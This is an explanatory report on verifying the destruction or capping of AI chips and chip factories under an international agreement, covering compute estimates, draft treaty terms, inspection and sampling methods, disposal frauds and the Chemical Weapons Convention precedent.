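# Could the destruction of AI computing capacity be verified?

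## What would be destroyed or capped, and what would count as verifying it?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large artificial-intelligence models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The resulting capacity for calculation is called compute. The most advanced AI needs a lot of compute, so people who want governments to slow or halt AI development have often sought to control the chips. Some propose that states destroy AI chips, dismantle the factories that make them, or cap both.

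Rival states are unlikely to accept such terms without verification. In arms control, this means gathering evidence from inspectors, records, satellites and spies on whether a party is keeping its promises. AI chips are easier to verify in some ways because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and only a handful of firms can make them. But they are also small and mostly owned by private companies, and a chip that trains a dangerous model can also run a translation service. How hard verification would be depends first on what a state has promised to give up.

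### From design to data centre

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The designer then sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a fabrication plant, or fab. The fab builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. Each wafer yields many separate pieces, called dies. The die that does the arithmetic is called the logic die.

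Very few companies can make leading-edge AI chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto the silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which weigh about 165 tons each. The main exception is Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC. Its Ascend chips, roughly 6% of the chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

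To become an AI chip, a logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply. HBM is the chip's most expensive component, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could make. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic into one unit in a step called advanced packaging. Other manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards, put the boards into servers and the servers into racks, and deliver the racks to data centres.

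An agreement would have to define which parts of this chain count as "computing capacity". Epoch AI's estimates of what AI chips cost to produce include the logic die, packaging, memory and small parts such as the board, but exclude network switches, ordinary host processors, cooling, power supply and the building. If a treaty used the same boundary, a state could destroy every chip it owned and still keep powered, cooled halls ready for new ones. Keeping them would affect breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons a limit would need to regain a dangerous capability.

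### The size of the world's stock

A simple count of chips is a poor guide to computing power, since a recent chip does several times the work of an older one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, works it out from each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the coarse number format common in AI work:

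H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from specifications, and real performance can differ.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take some months to install. According to a 29 October 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published that November, estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year.

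Cumulative sales were about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and multiplying by 2.6 gives a rough estimate of 31 million for mid-2026. Starting instead from the roughly 4 million sold in the last quarter of 2025, and assuming that quarterly sales grow at the 2.5-fold annual rate, also gives about 31 million. Both estimates use the same underlying data, so their agreement does little more than check the arithmetic. If the pace has held, the total will be approaching 50 million by the end of December 2026.

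*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher figure. It reports, using Epoch AI's data, that more than 60 very large sites totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Taken literally, that implies about 44 million worldwide. The 12 million includes sites still under construction, which may explain why this figure is higher.

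These figures are estimates of chip sales, and nobody has made an inventory. Epoch AI bases them on financial reports, company statements and analysts' guesses. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The estimates cover the five largest chip designers and do not subtract chips that have worn out.

AI compute is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Using data on purchases, it also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. This concentration mostly helps inspectors, because a few owners with good records hold most of the chips. But it makes negotiation awkward, because American companies would do nearly all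 of the destroying if every state had to come down to the same fixed ceiling.

### Stock, output and factories

An agreement could cover existing chips, future chips, and the factories and tools that make them. It could require any of these to be destroyed, disabled or capped. Destroying an item makes it and its parts permanently unusable. Disabling it stops it from working, but its owner could later reverse this. A cap limits the number of items but lets them stay in use.

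| | Destruction | Disablement | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | Crush or shred the chips, memory included | Cut the power, or lock the chips electronically | Set a ceiling on the H100-equivalents a state may hold |
| New output | Scrap chips as they leave the line | Ship only chips that arrive locked | Limit how many chips a state may make in a period |
| Production capacity | Dismantle fabs and break up the lithography machines | Idle a fab and put its tools under seal | Limit the number of fabs or of EUV machines |

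None of these would limit compute much on its own. If the world destroyed every AI chip but left the factories running, the industry would replace the entire end-2025 stock in well under a year at the sales rates projected above for the second half of 2026 (roughly 8 to 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter). If it closed the factories but left the chips alone, tens of millions of H100-equivalents would go on training and running models for most of their remaining life, which is several years for AI hardware. A serious limit on compute therefore has to cover both stock and production, and a verifier has to check millions of small chips held by many owners as well as a few enormous factories that are easy to find.

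The measures also differ in how long checking must continue. Inspectors who watch a chip being shredded don't need to check it again. A chip with its power cut must stay sealed or be visited regularly for as long as the agreement lasts. A cap requires an up-to-date count of chips, since old ones fail and are replaced.

"Compute cap" can also mean a limit on the computation used to develop a single AI model, and this is probably its most common meaning in the policy literature. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty for a global compute cap of this kind, which would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. A state could comply while owning any number of chips, as long as it never used them for a training run that exceeded the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to know how owners use their chips as well as how many there are.

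### Who has proposed what

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, sets out a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. The treaty would bind the United States and China first and other states later. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's individual arithmetic steps. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about four times as much.

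The draft enforces its limits on training by controlling hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, states would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into a small number of monitored facilities. A new technical body would oversee those facilities and track all new chips. Chip factories would operate under its monitoring or shut down. Either side could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because either would let a smaller cluster do more.

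The MIRI draft is mainly a plan to gather chips and monitor them, with destruction playing a smaller part. The technical body would oversee any chips being decommissioned or destroyed. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, and a state found in violation might have to give up hardware. A state that wanted to leave would give twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Destruction looks hard to avoid in that case, because monitoring would end when the state left.

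In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Commenters on the announcement described the plan as letting computing capacity keep growing while deliberately holding back progress in algorithms, which is close to the opposite of a cap on chips. One commenter preferred a variant, "Plan A*", that would heavily restrict the supply of compute and thereby slow progress in algorithms, and guessed that this alone could produce a delay of 15 to 30 years. The scenario also includes a "Plan S", which commenters who supported it took to mean a delay of more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

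Supporters of a slowdown therefore disagree about whether chips are the right thing to restrict. They agree more about who would have to sign, because both plans need the same two governments.

Neither government has taken this up as policy. As of December 2026, state policies on AI chips mostly restrict who may buy them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to Epoch AI, it tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. The United States and several allies also control exports of EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory. Some governments impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. None of these rules requires a state to destroy chips or make fewer of them. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that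 the political will for their agreement did not exist. The route MIRI sketches towards it starts with much smaller steps, in which the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and each country starts tracking its own chips.

### Correctness and completeness

Any of these agreements would begin with a declaration, a formal statement by each state of what it holds and where. Inspectors would then have to check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Both are standard terms in nuclear inspection.

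A hypothetical state has 10,000 AI chips. It declares 9,000 of them, at three data centres, with a serial number for each. Inspectors visit all three sites, match every serial number, follow every chip to a shredder and weigh what comes out. They can truthfully report that the state has destroyed everything it declared, but the other 1,000 chips are in a warehouse that it never mentioned. Every entry in the declaration was correct, and more care at the shredder would not have revealed that the declaration was incomplete.

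Conversely, the same state could declare all 10,000 chips but send 1,000 dummies to the shredder and keep the originals. Its declaration would be complete, but its account of the destruction would be false. Inspectors at the declared sites can catch this by opening a package, testing a chip before it is destroyed, or checking a serial number against the maker's records.

Verifying completeness requires evidence from somewhere else, such as a manufacturer's sales ledger, a power bill, a defector or a satellite image. It is also much harder, because it means showing that nothing undeclared exists anywhere on a state's territory. A declaration can be incomplete without anyone in government having lied, since the government might not know about every chip inside its borders. Private firms own most chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents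 into China.

### Which violations matter

No inspectorate could promise to find every hidden chip, and it would be a mistake to require that. The last few would cost more to find than all the rest together, and the search would reach into every office and university, even though a single graphics card poses no threat. Arms control has long used a lower standard. In 1988, at Senate hearings on the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification is effective if one side can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Applying this standard means deciding how large a violation is significant and how quickly it must be detected. For plutonium, nuclear inspectors set the quantity at eight kilograms, the amount at which they can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb.

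Nobody has agreed on such a number for AI chips, but one can estimate it. If training a model takes C operations and each chip sustains r operations a second, finishing in t seconds requires N = C ÷ (r × t) chips. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, a cheater would need roughly 1,000 H100s to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty days. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years.

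The invented state's warehouse therefore holds just enough chips to break the MIRI limit within a month. A thousand H100-equivalents is about 0.003% of a world stock of 31 million. At the 2025 prices above, they would cost about $31 million, which is very little for a state. If the parties worried only about models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the significant quantity would rise to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the stock. Hiding that many would mean hiding a data centre as large as Colossus 1, which was the biggest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A stricter limit on AI makes smaller caches dangerous, so the search for hidden chips has to be more nearly perfect.

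The number of hidden chips that inspectors can tolerate missing also depends on how long the chips could run before being found. A cheater with a year could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on about 80 H100s. Inspectors who expect to find a secret cluster within a month can therefore tolerate missing twelve times as many chips as inspectors who need a year.

All these figures are based on today's training methods. Scher and colleagues point out that as algorithms and data improve, developers can rapidly get more capability from the same amount of training compute, so a cache that was harmless when the parties signed might become dangerous. A critic of *AI 2040*, commenting under the AI Futures Project announcement, argued that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would not prevent this.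 The critic wanted to restrict the publication of such research and to put American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. A reply objected that both governments would then know of the method and could run it in secret. Another participant thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a discovery, believing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a limit on chips also slows the research that would undermine it, and the significant quantity shrinks slowly. If it is wrong, the quantity could become too small for inspectors to find, however many chips the parties had destroyed.

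## How could an inspector confirm that a chip has been destroyed?

An inspector can watch an industrial shredder ruin an AI chip in seconds, but can't tell by watching whether the object was a working chip, whether it was on the state's list, or whether someone had already removed the valuable parts. Most of the procedure deals with those questions. No treaty has yet required states to destroy AI chips, so nobody has tried the whole procedure. However, companies that dispose of old electronics take most of the same steps every day, as chemical weapons inspectors do with munitions, and fraudsters have found ways around many of those steps.

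### Making the list

Inspectors first need a list of individual chips to check off. Under Article V of the MIRI draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where they exist. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any chip, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

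Checking the register needs little technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. The version of the draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to destroy later, if a state kept violating the treaty.

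Comparing a list with what is physically present can reveal losses the owner missed. The bank Morgan Stanley did this while retiring servers from its branch offices and found that 42 were missing, according to *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), an announcement by the US financial regulator, the SEC. The bank had also hired a moving company to decommission thousands of servers and hard drives, although the company had no experience of destroying data. The movers sold thousands of devices to a third party, and the devices ended up on an internet auction site. The bank still hadn't recovered most of them when the SEC announced the penalty.

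### Telling a real chip from a dummy

Serial-number stickers are weak evidence that a particular chip has been destroyed, because they can be moved to other equipment. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants secretly sent large numbers of them on to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, they allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes.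 No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are true, an inspector who counted servers and read labels could have recorded equipment as present when it was already in China.

Electronic serial numbers are harder to move but can still be faked. According to the US Department of Justice, between 2017 and 2019 a group submitted more than 6,000 counterfeit iPhones with spoofed identification numbers to Apple for repair, hoping to get genuine replacements, and Apple lost more than $2.5 million.

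A chip's performance is much harder to fake. The MIRI draft defines an H100 as a chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and counts 80 gigabytes of memory for each. An inspector could therefore test a chip by timing a fresh set of calculations and filling its whole memory. The inspector would first have to disconnect the server from outside networks, or a real chip elsewhere could supply the answers. A hollow replica would fail at once, and a cheaper chip with a forged identity would be too slow. X-raying or cutting open a few chip packages would help catch subtler tricks.

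Such tests use fairly ordinary equipment. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* describes a Chinese repair company with a test area of 256 servers that simulates conditions in a data centre. Inspectors could test chips most easily in the data centre itself, where power and cooling are already in place, but someone could then swap the chips on the way to the shredder.

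Inspectors would put numbered seals on the racks or crates to guard against this, but seals can fail too. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring scheme for parties that distrust each other, and it does not rely on tamper-evident seals or hardware signing keys (secret numbers stored in devices and used to prove their identity) as the only defence against counterfeits. Inspectors would be wise to keep cameras on the sealed crates and test a second, smaller sample at the shredder.

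### How many chips to test

Testing every chip would be slow, but a random sample can work well. Suppose that a fraction f of the items in a pile are fake and that inspectors test n of them, chosen at random. The chance that every item in the sample is genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, the inspectors need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f)

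If 1% of the pile is fake, inspectors need to test 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 0.1% is fake, they need to test about 2,995. The number of tests is roughly three divided by the fraction of fakes they want to detect. The size of the pile hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 tests work about as well for five million chips as for fifty thousand.

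This favours inspectors when a large share of the pile is fake. The hypothetical state that sent 1,000 dummies to the shredder among 10,000 items faked 10% of its pile, and 29 tests would probably expose it. But the danger depends on how many chips a state keeps, not on their share of the pile, and 1,000 H100s are enough to break MIRI's training limit within a month. The same 1,000 dummies would be 0.1% of a pile of a million and 0.005% of a pile of 20 million. In the larger pile, inspectors would need about 60,000 tests for a similar chance of catching one. That is only 0.3% of the pile, so even this case looks manageable.

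Inspectors could also find nothing wrong in a sample even if the pile contained thousands of dummies. If 5,000 items in a pile of a million were dummies, a random sample of 299 would include none of them more than a fifth of the time.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose items independently and that the test always works. If a test catches only 80% of fakes, the sample needed for a pile that is 1% fake rises from 299 to 373. A worse problem is that chips come in racks, some of which hold 72. If the cheater has filled 1% of these racks entirely with dummies, testing all 288 chips in four racks has only about a 4% chance of finding any. Inspectors also have to choose the sample after the state has assembled the pile, and test it before anyone else can touch it.

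None of this says anything about chips outside the pile, such as those in the invented state's undeclared warehouse.

### From the test to the shredder

The best-documented disposal frauds happened between a device's arrival at the recycling plant and its supposed destruction. Apple hired a Canadian recycler, GEEP, to destroy old devices within 45 days of receiving them. Between January 2015 and December 2017, Apple recorded the serial numbers of about 576,000 iPhones, iPads and watches that it sent there. ITPro's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices* reports that, by Apple's count, GEEP allegedly resold 103,845 of them, or 18%.

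*The details on Apple's lawsuit against GEEP Canada* (Paben, 2020) describes court records that show how employees could defeat a destruction procedure. Apple alleged that employees moved devices into parts of the plant that the cameras didn't cover, altered the records to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out as "copper bearings". GEEP then issued certificates of destruction for them. GEEP accepted that the devices were resold but blamed three rogue employees, while Apple said that managers were involved. Paben also mentions a 2015 lawsuit, later settled, in which Microsoft accused an Arizona recycler of letting more than 70,000 Office key cards reach the black market instead of destroying them.

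Apple caught the scheme because it had the serial numbers and could see that phones it had sent for destruction were active on Chinese mobile networks. It thought its count of diverted devices was probably too low, because iPads that use only Wi-Fi never appear on those networks. AI chips in a private data centre wouldn't appear on them either, so inspectors would have to catch a diversion as it happened.

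The American recycler Total Reclaim promised its customers that it would not export hazardous waste to developing countries. Between 2008 and 2015, its owners secretly sent at least 8.3 million pounds of flat-screen monitors, which contain mercury, to Hong Kong, according to the US Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest's Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*. They kept the monitors at an undisclosed facility until shipping. The Basel Action Network, an environmental group, had certified the company, and its *NW's Largest E-Recycling Business Was A Fraud, Rules Federal Judge* reports that the owners passed the group's audits with false paperwork. The group caught them by hiding electronic trackers in monitors and following the signals to Hong Kong.

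Treaty inspectors could likewise hide trackers in some of the crates, and they could monitor the exits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain missile plants and sometimes X-ray them. A similar check would probably have exposed the copper bearings. Video monitoring is cheaper, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that remote inspections are easier to fake, for instance with a synthetic video feed. It describes in-person visits as effective but labour-intensive. A shorter trip to the shredder would make it harder to divert chips on the way, so it may be worth bringing mobile shredders to the largest data centres.

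In all these cases someone stole or cut corners for money, and the incentive would be far stronger with AI chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a worker could leave the building with a year's wages' worth of hardware in a bag. Even a state that intended to comply would have to guard against its own contractors. If the state wanted to cheat, it could order the guards to help, so inspectors would need to control the seals and the camera footage themselves.

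### What counts as destroyed

Official standards for destroying electronics are meant to protect data. The main American guideline is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition is Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). NIST's notice announcing that edition, also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The software vendor BitRaser lists the guideline's physical methods as melting, pulverizing, disintegrating, incinerating and shredding.

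The US National Security Agency (NSA) has stricter rules for its own equipment. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires staff to put solid-state devices through an approved disintegrator or burn them at more than 500°C. But the manual makes an exception for DRAM, a kind of memory that loses its contents without power. Staff can remove the power, including any backup batteries, and wait an hour. An AI chip's main memory is high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM, so by the NSA's standard it is "sanitized" an hour after it loses power, even though the chip still works.

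A treaty would therefore need its own standard for preventing reuse. One benefit of the NSA's exception is that an unplugged chip has little left in its memory for its owner to hide, which should make it easier to let foreign inspectors near it. The owner could first remove the server's disks and destroy them separately.

The NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), since superseded, required fragments with edges of about 2 millimetres. At that size, the logic die of an H100, which has an area of roughly 800 square millimetres, would be broken into about 200 pieces. Fewer would probably be enough, since a die snapped into five pieces is already unusable. It matters more that the machine breaks every part. Drilling a hole through the logic die would kill the chip but might leave the costly memory stacks beside it intact. Shredding also gives an inspector clearer evidence than burning, because silicon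 melts only above 1,400°C and a burnt die can look whole.

Inspectors would then check the residue by comparing each batch's weight before and after shredding and sieving the debris for large pieces. This guards against someone removing chips or memory inside the machine hall. The NSA manual tells staff to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, which helps secrecy but makes accounting harder, so treaty inspectors should weigh the debris before any mixing. Weighing alone can't detect a dummy that weighs the same as a chip. Chemical analysis might catch a crude dummy, but inspectors can't run a performance test on a chip that has already been shredded.

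The last step is to issue a certificate for each chip. According to Blancco, another vendor of erasure software, the updated NIST certificate should include the maker, model, serial number and method of destruction. GEEP's certificates show that such a document is unreliable when the company that profits from a fraud also writes it. Under a treaty, the inspectors should sign the certificate themselves and use it to close the matching entry in the register. A chip is missing if its entry stays open, and at least one certificate is false if two have the same serial number.

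### Broken chips

AI chips fail regularly, so a state could report working chips as broken and secretly keep them. It could also report broken chips honestly and repair them later. The Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) found around a dozen small companies in China that repair advanced Nvidia chips, mainly H100s, although the United States had banned their export to China. One of these companies has 256 test servers and handles up to 500 chips a month, The Decoder reports. A workshop of that size could assemble a dangerous cache of a thousand chips in about two months.

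Article V(7) of the MIRI draft tries to close this route by counting broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Scher and colleagues write, "Parties do not destroy AI chips without oversight." A certificate would record each destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell components without the technical body's permission.

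V(7) puts the burden of proof on the owner. Suppose a state has a million chips and 3% fail each year. If the state could remove failed chips from the register itself, 30,000 chips a year would leave the register without anyone checking where they went. Under V(7), they stay on the register until an inspector watches them being shredded. A state gains nothing by destroying chips without an inspector present, because the register still lists it as their owner. The ban on salvage matters because a chip with a failed processor may still have working memory, which someone could build into a new chip.

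The draft leaves the methods of destruction to an annex that nobody has written. Read literally, V(7) would forbid throwing away even a single broken graphics card without supervision, although the register covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The annex would presumably exempt such cards.

Broken chips would cause a different problem if a treaty required each side to destroy a certain share of its computing power. A state would send its dead chips first, and if those counted as working chips, it could meet much of its quota without losing any capacity. Inspectors would have to record whether each chip passed the performance test and give credit only for those that did. They would still shred the rest, after opening some to check that they were real chips and not dummies.

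### Time, cost and compensation

The estimate below treats the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 as 20 million separate chips and assumes that states have already gathered them in declared facilities. The times are guesses meant only to show the scale of the work.

| Task | Assumption | Needed to finish in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Check serial numbers | Two inspectors scan one chip a minute, eight hours a day | 167 pairs of inspectors |
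| Test a sample | 60,000 chips, half an hour of an inspector's time for each | 15 inspectors |
| Remove chips from servers | Ten minutes of a technician's time for each chip | About 1,700 technicians |
| Shred | One chip every ten seconds on each line, 16 hours a day | 14 shredding lines |
| Watch the shredding | Four inspectors on each line in each of two shifts | 112 inspectors |

This comes to about 460 inspectors, or perhaps 600 allowing for travel and leave. Taking servers apart needs far more people than shredding, so shredding would not be the bottleneck. Chips scattered among thousands of small owners would slow the whole process. The 14 lines would destroy only about five million chips a quarter, well below projected sales for late 2026, so the stock could keep growing even while the shredders ran.

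If each chip and its circuit board weigh 2 kilograms, the waste comes to 40,000 tonnes, about eleven times the weight of the monitors that Total Reclaim exported. Proper disposal of those monitors would have cost the company about $2.6 million, according to the US Department of Justice, or about 31 cents a pound. At that rate, disposing of the chips would cost around $28 million. The MIRI draft's ban on salvage applies only to components, so smelters could still recover copper and gold from the fragments. With wages of $200,000 a year for each inspector and $100,000 for each technician, the whole operation would cost a few hundred million dollars. Monitors are a poor stand-in for AI chips, but even if disposal cost ten times as much, the total would still be in the hundreds of millions.

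The chips themselves are worth far more. At the 2025 price, 20 million H100s would cost about $625 billion. If the five large American technology companies still own about 71% of them, their share is about $440 billion. Scher and colleagues cite the Takings Clause of the US Constitution as a way to bring American chips into monitored facilities. The clause lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. Their plan would leave many chips with their owners, so the case for compensation would be much clearer if the chips were destroyed, though the amount would be open to dispute. Used chips are worth less than new ones, and a treaty that banned their main use would lower the price further. The owners would answer that the treaty had caused the fall, and they might also claim for lost business and empty data centres.

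Compensation could also help verification. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay arguing for eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them, suggests that governments buy out the companies involved and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps with a large mark-up. Such an offer might bring in chips that appear on no register, which sampling cannot do. It would also attract forgers, as Apple found when it replaced old iPhones with new ones. A government paying more than $31,000 per chip would have to test every one before paying.

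## What does the destruction of chemical weapons show?

Chemical weapons are the best precedent for destruction under inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans them and requires every member to destroy any it has. Eight countries declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, had confirmed that all the declared weapons were gone. But Libya and Syria had left weapons out of their declarations, and most of what is now known about the undeclared ones emerged only after their governments fell.

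### Following a weapon to its destruction

The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, first requires a state to declare its chemical weapons. The state must give the coordinates of each store, a map of its bunkers, the number of munitions of each type and size, and the nominal weight of chemical in each. It must also report large transfers since 1946, which lets inspectors compare one country's exports with another's imports. After the declaration, nothing may leave a store except to be destroyed. Maintenance staff may not replace a munition's casing or contents, since that would make it easy to swap in a dummy.

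Inspectors then check the inventory and put seals on the store while they count. According to the OPCW's text of the annex, later visits come at 48 hours' notice, on dates the owner shouldn't be able to predict. Inspectors decide which munitions to examine and can tag some for sampling. The tag shows whether anyone has tried to remove or alter it. Sampling may happen much later, but it must happen before the destruction campaign ends.

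Tags could work for chips too. Inspectors could tag a random set in a data centre and test them at the shredder, using only a small test bench. But a cheater could still replace the untagged chips on the way there. The annex partly solves this problem by letting inspectors tag more items in the destruction plant's holding area, when the owner has little time left to react.

Preparing a plant takes most of a year. The OPCW drafts an inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction begins, visits the plant at least 240 days before, and gets access at least 60 days before to check its monitoring instruments. During the destruction campaign, the state must announce each shipment at least four hours before it leaves the store, and inspectors count the items when the shipment arrives.

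Inspectors have access to the plant throughout destruction. They may check the holding area, the quantity going in, the process itself, the end product and the mutilation of the metal parts. They can account for the chemical by comparing its declared weight with the weight drained from the munitions, and by following the analysis of samples. They may use the plant's own instruments if they can authenticate the data. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirms the state's figure for the amount destroyed. A recycler like GEEP would have found these checks much harder to evade.

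The annex defines destruction by its result. A state must convert its chemicals in an "essentially irreversible way" into a form that nobody could use to make weapons, and must make its munitions permanently unusable. Each state picks its own method, although it may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. A chip treaty could likewise let states choose the machines they use to destroy chips, as long as nobody could reuse the fragments.

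### Closing the factories

Production plants came under separate rules, set out in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. A state had 90 days to close its plants, and inspectors first visited within the next 30 days. Closing a plant meant disconnecting the production equipment, blocking the pipes so that no chemicals could enter or leave, and cutting road and rail access for heavy transport. The state then had to destroy the equipment and buildings, within ten years for plants that made the most dangerous chemicals and within five years for the rest.

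The rules measured progress in destroying the most dangerous plants by annual production capacity. A state with more than an agreed level had to destroy the excess within eight years, so the largest producers had to cut capacity first. States also had to destroy any plant that supplied one marked for destruction or filled munitions with its product. If a chip treaty copied this, dismantling a fab could also mean dismantling the memory and packaging plants that served it.

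A state could temporarily turn a production plant into a destruction plant, but only if restarting production there would take at least as long as at a closed plant. This condition in effect set a minimum breakout time, the time a state would need to resume production. States could also ask to convert a plant permanently to peaceful use.

Fourteen countries declared 97 production plants, according to India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, seven of which the OPCW was still monitoring. Japan declared a sarin plant that had belonged to a religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, so a state can have to account for private production it never wanted. Converting a plant preserves some of its value, but inspectors have to keep returning for years.

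### The result, the delays and the cost

The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the last declared munition, an American one, was destroyed at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Another OPCW notice (2023) gives the final total as 72,304 tonnes of chemicals. The NACWC puts 70,493 tonnes of this in Category 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals, and counts 2,053 inspections during the destruction. The declared stocks included about 8.7 million munitions and containers. Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so the two countries held almost all of the total.

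Inspectors have an excellent record of verifying the destruction of declared chemical weapons. They tracked an enormous quantity of dangerous material through dozens of plants, and no state is known to have diverted a large part of its declared stock while they were monitoring it.

Keeping to the timetable went much worse. The annex required original members to destroy 1% of their Category 1 weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them by April 2007. It allowed extensions up to April 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, more than eleven years after the last permitted date. The other members could have declared them in violation, but agreed in 2011 to let them continue, with extra reporting.

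Safety concerns caused much of the delay. Old rockets leaked, plants had to control toxic emissions, and people living near American depots objected to incineration. Congress ordered the army to study alternatives to incineration, and the two plants that eventually used these methods, in Colorado and Kentucky, were the last to finish. The NACWC describes the whole process as much more difficult and costly than expected.

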